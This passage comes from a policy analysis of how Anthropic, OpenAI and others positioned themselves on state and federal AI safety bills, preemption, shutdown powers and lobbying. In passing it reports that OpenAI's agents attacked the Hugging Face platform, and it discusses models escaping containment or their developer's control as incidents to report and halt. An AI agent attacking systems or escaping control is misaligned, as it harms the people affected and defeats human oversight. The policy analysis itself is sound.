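OpenAI objected that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the dangers legislators feared. The amendment's text only partly supports this objection, because it schedules the evaluations by date and does not require a developer to wait for one before releasing a model. A developer might still delay a release for fear of a bad report, or its safety staff might spend some weeks answering the evaluator's questions.

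Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. The Massachusetts evaluations, he told Ryan, would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. His complaint about frequency is fair if a developer's models have barely changed since the last evaluation, and legislators could address it by letting the evaluator write a short update in that case. But Fowler also implicitly concedes the supporters' main point, that the Illinois audit doesn't examine the models themselves.

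Fowler's other objection was that inconsistent state laws don't make anyone safer: "It just means confusion." Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, gave a good example of real confusion at a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. A company can't solve that problem by following the stricter rule, because the requirements conflict.

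The Massachusetts and Illinois rules don't conflict in this way. A developer that has its models evaluated every 120 days breaks no rule in Illinois, and one yearly audit could perhaps serve both states. The developer does face the extra cost of at least three evaluations a year on top of the audit. Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, but these duties apply only to large frontier developers.

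Others on the panel thought variation had benefits. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, described the states as "laboratories of democracy" whose results Congress could use. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, which would give companies the uniformity they ask for at the strictest state's level. An adviser can ask a company that complains of inconsistency whether it would accept Butler's proposal.

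### What the Massachusetts positions cost

Anthropic probably risked more by supporting the Massachusetts proposal than by taking any of its other positions in these disputes. The Senate had passed a bill that included the evaluations, but Governor Maura Healey's version left them out, and both she and the House still had to agree, so a well-known developer's support could have made a difference. If the proposal became law, outsiders would examine Anthropic's best models several times a year and publish their disagreements with the company. Anthropic could easily have joined OpenAI in recommending the Illinois law instead, since Anthropic had already endorsed that law.

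How much Anthropic would give up depends on what it already does. The company favours evaluations every four to six months, so the Senate's 120-day interval is at the strict end of the range it prefers. If it already publishes regular risk reports and gives outside testers access to its models, the new law would mainly take away its freedom to stop, to choose what the testers see and to decide what they publish. Those losses are real, but smaller than the burden on a developer that does none of this yet.

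OpenAI's managers may also have opposed the bill because they sincerely believe that the evaluations would delay useful products for little gain in safety. Still, the company's choice shows that, given the burden of the evaluations, it preferred the less demanding law, and an adviser can reasonably give less weight to its general statements in favour of oversight.

By early September the conference committee had not decided whether to keep the evaluations. It had no immediate deadline, because new rules let Massachusetts legislators take up conference bills after the end of July (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). In early October Finegold was still arguing that states should act while Congress does not (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a later overview by the lawyer Jonathan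 Tam, covers California, New York, Illinois and a narrower law in Connecticut but not Massachusetts, which suggests that the proposal had not become law when he wrote it.

### California: support on the day of signature

Two 2026 California bills on outside verifiers, SB 813 and AB 1405, show how much timing matters. Anthropic backed them in August, while OpenAI waited until the day the governor signed them in September.

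By the reasoning above, OpenAI's endorsement had no expected downside for the company, because it could no longer affect whether the bills became law. The endorsement still had some value. A company that has publicly welcomed a law will find it more awkward to challenge it in court or ask for its repeal, and the endorsement may encourage other states to pass similar laws. But a company that disliked the bills and wanted good relations with the state would have endorsed them too.

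OpenAI had also published a post on 9 September asking for mandatory national rules, and its positions on state bills changed over the year. In the spring it backed a liability shield and then an audit in Illinois. In August it argued against going further in Massachusetts, and in September it welcomed California's verifiers. The company may have changed its mind about the danger. In July its own agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which PYMNTS connects with growing concern about rogue agents. OpenAI also had more reason to want public trust after the attack, and to want a national law as the number of state laws grew.

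These explanations predict different behaviour on undecided bills. If OpenAI has changed its view of the danger, it should support some costly state duties before the vote, including in states where it could still hope for a weaker law. If it mainly wants a national standard, it should accept demanding federal duties but resist new state ones. If it mainly wants public trust, it should keep endorsing laws once they are sure to pass.

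### When strict rules are good for business

Anthropic's choices in Illinois and Massachusetts also have an unflattering explanation. The company markets itself partly on safety. A law that makes every large developer undergo outside evaluation would cost Anthropic less than it would cost competitors that have spent less on testing, and the published reports would give Anthropic independent proof of its claims to show customers. A strict law may therefore be profitable for Anthropic, and endorsing a profitable law doesn't show that a company would give up profit for safety.

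This weakens the inference but doesn't invalidate it. In the earlier calculation, 10 percent of indifferent companies would endorse the strict bill, and an endorsement raised the probability of commitment to 86 percent. Suppose instead that a third of indifferent companies would profit from the law and are as likely to endorse it as committed companies are. An endorsement then raises the probability only to 69 percent.

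An outside evaluation is also riskier for a company with a reputation for safety, because a bad report would hurt it more if its customers had chosen it for being careful. Suppose a good report would bring Anthropic 200 in new business and a bad one would cost it 1,000. It would expect to gain from the evaluations only if the chance of a bad report was below one in six. Even an endorsement made out of self-interest would therefore be evidence that its managers expected to pass. The public has good reason to care about that, although managers can be wrong about their own company.

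An adviser can tell whether a company is acting from conviction or for commercial advantage by checking whether it supports a strict rule that would hurt its own business. For a company with strong testing but weak security, that might be a demanding security standard.

### The positions side by side

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | What the choice distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444: safety plan and liability shield | Opposed | Backed | Whether a company wants protection from lawsuits enough to take criticism for it. Opposition cost little, because the bill was unlikely to pass |
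| Illinois SB 3261: safety and child protection plans, liability for harm to children | Backed | Backed the rival SB 3444 | Little about commitment to safety, unless the company has many young users |
| Illinois SB 315: yearly third-party audit | Backed | Backed | Companies that accept an audit from opponents such as Chamber of Progress, but not Anthropic from OpenAI |
| Massachusetts proposal: yearly audit and evaluations every 120 days | Backed while the outcome was open | Opposed in August, preferring the Illinois model; Google also opposed | Willingness to let outsiders judge the models themselves. Commercial advantage could also explain support |
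| California SB 813 and AB 1405: outside verifiers | Backed in August | Backed on the day of signature | Support that could affect the outcome from support that could not |

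## Checking what the law would stop others from doing

A company gives up less by supporting a strict state law if Congress later overrides that law. A federal bill can add duties for AI developers and still leave them with less regulation overall if it cancels stricter state laws, blocks new ones, or takes powers away from courts and other federal officials. An adviser should therefore list what a bill would stop others from doing as carefully as what it would require of developers.

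### One audit rule under a ceiling and a floor

Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Suppose Congress passed a law requiring an audit every two years. With ceiling preemption, Illinois could no longer enforce its yearly rule. Floor preemption would leave the Illinois rule in force because it is stricter than the federal one.

The federal law would also cover developers in states with no audit rule, but that would add little. The largest developers sell their models across the country, so the Illinois audit already examines practices that affect people in Texas and Ohio. The ceiling would halve the number of audits and extend them only to the few developers, if any, that stay out of Illinois.

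When a federal law is stricter than any state's, the kind of preemption matters only if a state later wants to go further. If Congress required an audit every six months, for example, developers would go through 20 in ten years with either kind. Suppose the federal law is worth 30 units a year to the public and never changes, while state laws would be worth 20 in the first year and 5 more each year after that as legislators learned from experience. Over three years, the federal law is worth 90 and the state laws 75. The totals are equal at 150 after five years, and after ten the state laws lead by 425 to 300. In this example, the public gains from a ceiling that expires after three years but loses from a permanent one, unless a regulator can strengthen the federal rules in the meantime. An expiry date and a power to update the rules are therefore important parts of a preemption clause.

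A federal floor also has a drawback, because someone has to decide whether a state's law is stricter than the federal one. This is easy when one law requires an audit every year and the other every two years, but harder when the state requires evaluations every 120 days and the federal law requires them every six months by government-licensed evaluators. Developers and states could spend years in court over such comparisons.

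### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Senator Ted Cruz promoted the first attempt in Congress, the ten-year moratorium. The Senate stripped it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. It would have suspended state laws without giving the public anything in exchange.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). States with such laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state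 AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules, so under its plan there would be no such body to make the national rules stricter later.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It paired federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill does not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. The word "federalize" evidently caused confusion, since the Washington Examiner's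 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would leave such laws in force.

Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum requirements now set by state law into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said any such bill "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a useful standard.

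The sponsors then broke the draft into smaller bills. The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Trade associations expressed much of the industry's position on these bills. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft, while the union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen were among those that objected to its preemption clause. The nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act did not include the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). OpenAI called for mandatory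 national rules in September but left open what it would accept in a preemption clause. Anthropic went further than any of these and wrote its own bill, which is easiest to judge against the FRONTIER Act.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add and remove

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reports. Despite the word "new", the clause seems to cover existing state laws, because it also forbids states to enforce such obligations, and Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it is aimed at.

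The bill's ceiling on state laws has no expiry date. Keith reported that at a panel in December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised the proposal for overriding state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". The June draft had that three-year limit, but the bill the sponsors introduced does not, so his objection applies even more strongly to the bill.

The ban also protects more companies than the bill regulates. The federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the ban on state rules covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a company trained a dangerous model with half that much computing, the FRONTIER Act would require nothing of it, and no state could make it publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the department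 could not extend the duties to such a company.

States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people and businesses use AI, and their laws protecting children. California's whistleblower protections also appear to survive, since they fall outside the three areas the FRONTIER Act would preempt. This matters because the Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, although the June draft did, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

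In return, the bill would go beyond existing state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them every year. All three state laws let developers choose their own standards. Developers would also have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Each day of a violation would count separately, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million instead of the $1 million that California allows for a single violation. State attorneys general could sue to collect these federal penalties.

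The largest developers would also have to hire an evaluator, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge at least every six months whether their safety measures were adequate. The requirement would cover companies that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Unlike an Illinois auditor, this evaluator would judge the developer's plan itself.

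The bill limits what federal officials and victims' families can do, as well as what states can do. Any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's new emergency procedure for suspending dangerous models. The bill also protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, so the families of people killed by a model could not sue an evaluator for negligently approving it. The bill does not give developers this protection.

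Even with these defects, the FRONTIER Act would probably protect the public more at first than the three state laws it overrides. The objection to its ceiling is about later years, when states might want to go further. The power to update the minimum requirements only partly answers this objection, because an Under Secretary who opposed regulation could leave them weak and the states could not step in.

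### The patchwork argument in Congress

Supporters of a ceiling argue that developers need one set of rules. When the June draft appeared, MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quoted Representative Erin Houchin as saying America should not fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Representative Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act's uniform standards for the same reason in a press release from Representative Obernolte's office.

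In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that he expected from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

The analysis also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. These figures are a poor argument for the FRONTIER Act in particular. Only one of the three state frontier laws, SB 53, had been enacted by November 2025, so nearly all of the 131 laws must cover other subjects, and many would stay in force under the bill. Developers who complain about a patchwork of frontier safety laws can cite only three, all based on the same template.

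A better argument for federal rules on catastrophic risk is that a model trained in one state can cause harm in all of them, and a state that hosts a profitable developer may hesitate to regulate it. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept authority over matters such as child safety and fraud. But Congress could address these risks by setting a minimum standard that states could exceed.

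On the same panel, the privacy advocate Alan Butler suggested that ordinary conflict preemption would suffice if the federal law were strong enough. Under that doctrine, courts set aside a state rule when a company can't obey both it and the federal law, or when the rule obstructs Congress's aims. Matt Schruers of CCIA said "preemption for its own sake" was not the objective and the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. An adviser could ask him which state duties a harmonised law should keep.

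### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out its main terms. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act (Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The two compare as follows:

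| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm that a model must threaten before the government can halt it** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same |
| **Who can halt a model** | The Secretary of Commerce, by order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| **Role of the court** | Reviews a final order afterwards and can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question beforehand, without deferring to the department or the evaluator |
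| **Models used only inside the company** | Covered | Covered |
| **Evaluators** | Need a federal licence, which the department can revoke | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| **Who hires the evaluator** | The developer | The developer, which may pay as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| **Evaluator who finds an imminent danger** | Must tell the Secretary within 72 hours | Must tell the department within 72 hours |
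| **Later federal rules** | Minimum requirements for safety frameworks and evaluators | No power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
| **State rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports** | Overridden | Overridden |
| **State action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk** | No specific ban | Banned |

The trigger is the same in both bills and matches California's definition. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the figures are too high. He says the attack on Hugging Face in July, which killed nobody, would not have triggered anything. That claim is too strong. The figures apply to harm that a model threatens to cause, even if it hasn't happened yet, so an attack that hurt nobody could still be evidence of a larger danger. The reporting requirements are also separate from the power to halt a model. The FRONTIER Act would require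 a report of any loss of control, and Anthropic says its draft requires one when a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems. Mowshowitz is right that neither bill's power to halt a model would cover one capable of killing 40 people at a time.

### Who could stop a dangerous model

Suppose an evaluator tells the Commerce Department that a model is about to escape its developer's control. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could order the company to stop using the model the same day, without warning if the danger was too urgent to give it. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to prepare a case and persuade a judge, and the company could keep running the model until the judge ruled.

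The draft also instructs the judge to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that it doesn't instruct the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. He adds that the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. A judge is unlikely to ignore the danger, since the case would be about it, but only the developer's lawyers would have such an instruction to cite.

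Whether officials should be able to stop a model before a court hearing depends on how often they would be right that it is dangerous. Suppose a hearing takes two weeks, stopping a safe model for that long costs $1 billion, and leaving a dangerous one running costs an expected $10 billion. Stopping first is then better if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in eleven. Officials who act in good faith and are right one time in five should therefore have the power to stop models first, but officials who use it to punish companies they dislike, and are right one time in twenty, should have to ask a judge. Mowshowitz stresses that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. If leaving a dangerous model running cost an expected $100 billion, stopping first would be better whenever the chance of danger was above about one in a hundred.

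The most careful defence of Anthropic's draft, by Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, is also based on distrust of officials. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable", although weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key ways. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit rulemaking and shutdown powers, because those are the powers a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. Hashim describes it as a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted, and Mowshowitz says the government has already shown with Anthropic's model Fable 5 that it can stop a model without any formal procedure and argue about it afterwards.

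The text of the FRONTIER Act gives this worry some support. No court could review the Secretary's first, provisional order, except on constitutional claims. A company could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary would run it. Even if the company asked for one on the day it received the order, 37 days could pass before the order lapsed or became a final one that a court could review. A developer with an annual run rate of $47 billion that earned half its revenue from the model would lose about $2.4 billion in sales over those 37 days. A Secretary could use the threat of such an order to extract concessions unrelated to safety.

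Congress could fix this defect without requiring a court order in advance. It could let the Secretary stop a model at once but require a judge to confirm the order within, say, five days. Anthropic's draft goes much further than fixing the defect requires, so distrust of the executive explains only part of the draft.

Another model is workplace safety law, which Anthropic cites. Under that law, the government has to ask a court to stop an imminent danger, but Mowshowitz points out that the judge can grant a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The comparison helps Anthropic only if its bill would let a judge act as quickly.

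Distrust of federal officials also can't explain why the draft would stop states from suspending a model. If anything, someone who feared that a president would abuse or neglect that power should want other authorities to have some of it. Calvin considers this the most outrageous part of the draft. He says the bill would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now, because it would limit what state courts can do. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place. A clause like Anthropic's might rule out such an order, depending on its final wording and on which court hears the case. The draft preserves state liability law, so victims could still sue for compensation, but only after they had been harmed.

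### Evaluators without licences and rules that stay fixed

Both bills let the developer choose its evaluator. They differ mainly in what happens to an evaluator who is too lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would revoke an evaluator's licence for approving models with inadequate safeguards, while under Anthropic's draft, evaluators certify themselves. Bullock calls licensing the bare minimum, because without it evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Experiments in which firms paid their own auditors support this worry. He also asks whether Anthropic would trust its competitors to choose well. This is a problem for Anthropic itself, since a rival could hire a lenient evaluator and advertise the result as equal to Anthropic's.

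The preemption is more serious because the draft gives the Commerce Department no power to make rules. States could not strengthen their laws on the subjects the draft covers, so improvements would have to wait for another act of Congress. This matches the earlier example, where the federal law stays at 30 while the states would have moved ahead. The lack of rulemaking power also conflicts with Anthropic's request, when it endorsed SB 53, for rules that regulators could update.

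The draft would also have overridden state rules on third-party evaluation, such as the ones Anthropic had backed in Massachusetts two months earlier. If Anthropic already expected Congress to replace state rules with federal ones, backing the Massachusetts rules was less risky than it seemed and is weaker evidence of commitment. But the federal rules would still have required evaluations, which a company trying to escape them would not have offered.

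Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, compared the draft with Anthropic's federal framework from June. In that framework, Anthropic had said that Congress should not override state law without a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores argued that the draft was weaker than the framework and, on some points, such as reporting deadlines and internal use, weaker than existing state laws. He concluded that, under Anthropic's June standard, the bill should not have overridden any state law.

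The draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim says it has good provisions on company security and ways to handle containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Bullock adds that evaluation would be ongoing and evaluators would have better access to information, although he thinks the access clause may violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. These provisions would substantially burden Anthropic, and a company that only wanted to get rid of state laws would have had little reason to write them.

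### Anthropic's four replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. He said that the draft translated the company's framework into legislative language and left out some of what it wanted, partly because ideas such as controlling the pace of AI development were too new. He then addressed four criticisms:

- **Preemption.** Cimino said Congress should override state law on AI safety only with a very strong federal standard, and then narrowly. Anthropic would revise the clause to make clearer that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a lab's capacity to shut down a model.
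- **Halting a model.** He defended the need for a court, because the government could abuse the power, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody could use the power when it was needed. He did not promise a specific change.
- **The trigger.** The figures came from California law, he said, and it was probably time to reconsider them.
- **The summer's incidents.** The draft already covered internal use and containment failures. Anthropic was working on stricter incident reporting, requirements for evaluators and ways to stop labs from shopping for a lenient one.

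Anthropic commits to changing the draft only in the first reply, and in the others it shows only that it is willing to discuss the problems. Cimino also said that the power to halt a model would not replace the government's national security authorities or export controls. But Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, so an adviser should ask for wording that makes clear whether the government could still use those other powers to halt one.

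Mowshowitz found the replies inadequate. He argues that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so Anthropic had shown it would accept a compromise weaker than one already before Congress. Cimino answers that some members of Congress won't pass any AI safety law unless it limits regulation, so a useful bill has to offer them something. That may be true, but the FRONTIER Act already offered them such a limit and had a Republican sponsor, so Anthropic needs another reason for weakening the rules on evaluators and shutdowns.

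The draft's timing could be explained in two ways. Mowshowitz had expected developers to seek preemption during the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of a new Congress. Hashim wrote that stronger state laws were imminent, so the draft may have been meant to prevent them. Anthropic might instead have believed that a Republican Congress would pass a modest bill soon and that waiting risked another year without any federal rules. An adviser can test these explanations by checking whether Anthropic keeps asking for the ceiling now that a stricter federal law has become more likely.

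### A proposed floor

The election gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would make Section 9(b) a floor, allowing state laws that are more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

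The outline gives developers a specific proposal to support or oppose. Cimino described a narrow override that leaves states an important role, which is much closer to Trahan's floor than to his company's October draft, so Anthropic could support the floor without contradicting him. A company that mainly wants uniform rules could oppose the floor and still be consistent, because a floor lets state laws continue to differ, but it should then accept a ceiling as strict as the strictest state law.

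Trahan's proposal may not become law soon. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump, whose administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, could veto the bill. None of the speakers at the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Until it does, the state laws remain in force, and a company can oppose a new state bill by arguing that federal rules are coming. An adviser who hears that argument should ask which federal bill the company supports and whether that bill would let the state keep a stricter rule.

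## Looking behind the endorsement: lobbying, money and agenda-setting

A company can endorse a bill while its lobbyists ask for changes, its trade association opposes the bill and its executives help pay for a campaign against the sponsor. An adviser should therefore compare the company's public position with what it does through these other channels, and ask how far it has influenced which questions legislators consider. Much of this happens in private, so the evidence often shows that a company tried to influence a law but not whether it succeeded.

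### What lobbying disclosures reveal

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most. In 13 of the interviews, experts named advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners as well as formal lobbying. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

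The interviews record outsiders' perceptions, since the sample excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They also took place before Anthropic or OpenAI had taken a position on any of the state bills. Most of the experts worried about AI companies' influence but did not think the companies had already captured American AI policy.

Federal disclosures offer a partial check, because companies must report each quarter what they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise. The figures for 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026):

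| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
| April to June | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| July to September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives more exact totals for the first half of the year. With the third quarter added, the nine-month total is $5.64 million for Anthropic and $3.75 million for OpenAI.

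Both companies began with small lobbying budgets. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year (Axios, *Tech lobbying watch*, 2023). OpenAI spent $380,000 in all of 2023 (PYMNTS, *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, 2025). They still spend much less than the largest technology companies. Meta alone spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), more than two and a half times what Anthropic and OpenAI spent together.

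These sums are also tiny next to the companies' revenue. A developer with a run rate of $47 billion takes in $2.11 million about every 24 minutes, so lobbying spending is a poor measure of how much a company cares about a law.

The totals show even less about what the company wants. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a bill in a filing doesn't show whether a company supports or opposes a particular provision. In the third quarter, for example, Anthropic lobbied on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to make data-centre developers pay for the electricity their centres use (UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026)). Anthropic could have been asking for a stronger or weaker requirement.

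OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. This protection could let developers warn one another about an attack, but if badly written, it could also let them share information that helps them avoid competing. An adviser who finds an entry like this should ask the company for the wording it proposed.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. The disclosures can't support a claim that broad. Anthropic, which spends more than OpenAI, has publicly backed audits and outside evaluations. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was more cautious, telling the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry.

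Infobae warns that Nvidia's lobbying spending is not exactly comparable with that of Anthropic and OpenAI, because Nvidia reported its total under a definition from tax law, while the other two used the one in the lobbying law. The method Anthropic and OpenAI use excludes lobbying of state governments. Most of the endorsements at issue concern state bills, so an adviser also needs the lobbying records of California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts.

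### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

OpenAI's dealings with the European Union are useful for comparing its public position with its private one. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licences.

A month later, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had been asking European officials for lighter rules. His article drew on documents the magazine had obtained through freedom of information requests, and Wei and colleagues cite it as an example of the gap between public and private positions. The draft EU AI Act placed heavy duties, such as human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued in a paper it gave to officials in September 2022 that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it for high-risk purposes. On that view,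 customers would bear most of the duties.

The documents don't prove that Altman's testimony was insincere. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before he testified and two months before it released ChatGPT, so the company may have changed its mind. Altman was also talking about licences for systems more powerful than GPT-3. A company can consistently want strict rules for dangerous future models and light rules for the ones it already sells. OpenAI said in its defence that European policymakers had asked for its comments.

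Altman's statements after the hearing are more informative. Later in May he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, although he soon said that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI was more enthusiastic about the licensing agency, which was only a proposal, than about the Act, which was a real bill close to a vote.

OpenAI got part of what it had asked for. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave developers of general-purpose AI a separate set of duties instead of treating the technology as high-risk in itself. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar treatment, so we can't tell from the outcome how much OpenAI contributed.

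An adviser making this kind of comparison should use statements about the same provision and the same kind of model, made as close together in time as possible. Private documents are harder to get in Washington because the federal Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, though it does cover agencies such as the Commerce Department, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied.

### Who signed the EU code of practice

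In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by following it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral all signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

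Signing the code committed these companies to less than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Act binds Meta, which did not sign, as much as it binds the signatories, so signing adds only the code's requirements that go beyond the Act. In return, signatories get a simpler way to prove that they comply. OpenAI soon asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that had signed as compliant in California too.

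Birhane, Angius and colleagues write in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) that drafters diluted the code at each stage, with industry taking part, until protections for human rights became optional. They rely on a critical commentary, so an adviser would want to compare the drafts directly. If they are right, the companies that signed the final code were endorsing a text that had already been weakened with industry's participation.

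Mistral's signature shows how little this evidence can prove. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had lobbied for the company. According to Wei and colleagues, he sought a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from regulatory requirements. By signing in 2025, Mistral accepted a way of complying with the Act, but it may still have wished that the Act did not apply to it.

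### Trade associations as a second voice

A company can endorse a law publicly while its trade association opposes it. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two of the European experts thought that larger companies have more control over an association's decisions. Another expert said that "industry consensus" is by far the biggest channel of influence because governments often defer to it. A letter from an association can seem to express that consensus.

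Associations may also make a different kind of argument from their members. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, trade associations and coalitions cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as individual companies did, and government documents about 2.3 times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies make an informal case and associations make the legal one. The numbers fit that idea, but associations would show the same pattern if they simply employed more lawyers.

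Membership in an industry group alone isn't evidence that a company opposes an AI bill. A company may stay in a group that opposes the bill because it values the group's work on taxes or trade. The group may also not lobby. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy, and Reuters reported that it did not plan to lobby.

If a company endorses a bill that its association opposed, it could write to the committee to say that the association doesn't speak for it. Such a letter takes little effort and makes the company's position clear. A company that refuses to send one is asking legislators to trust its endorsement while it still benefits from the association's opposition.

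### Election money from companies and from executives

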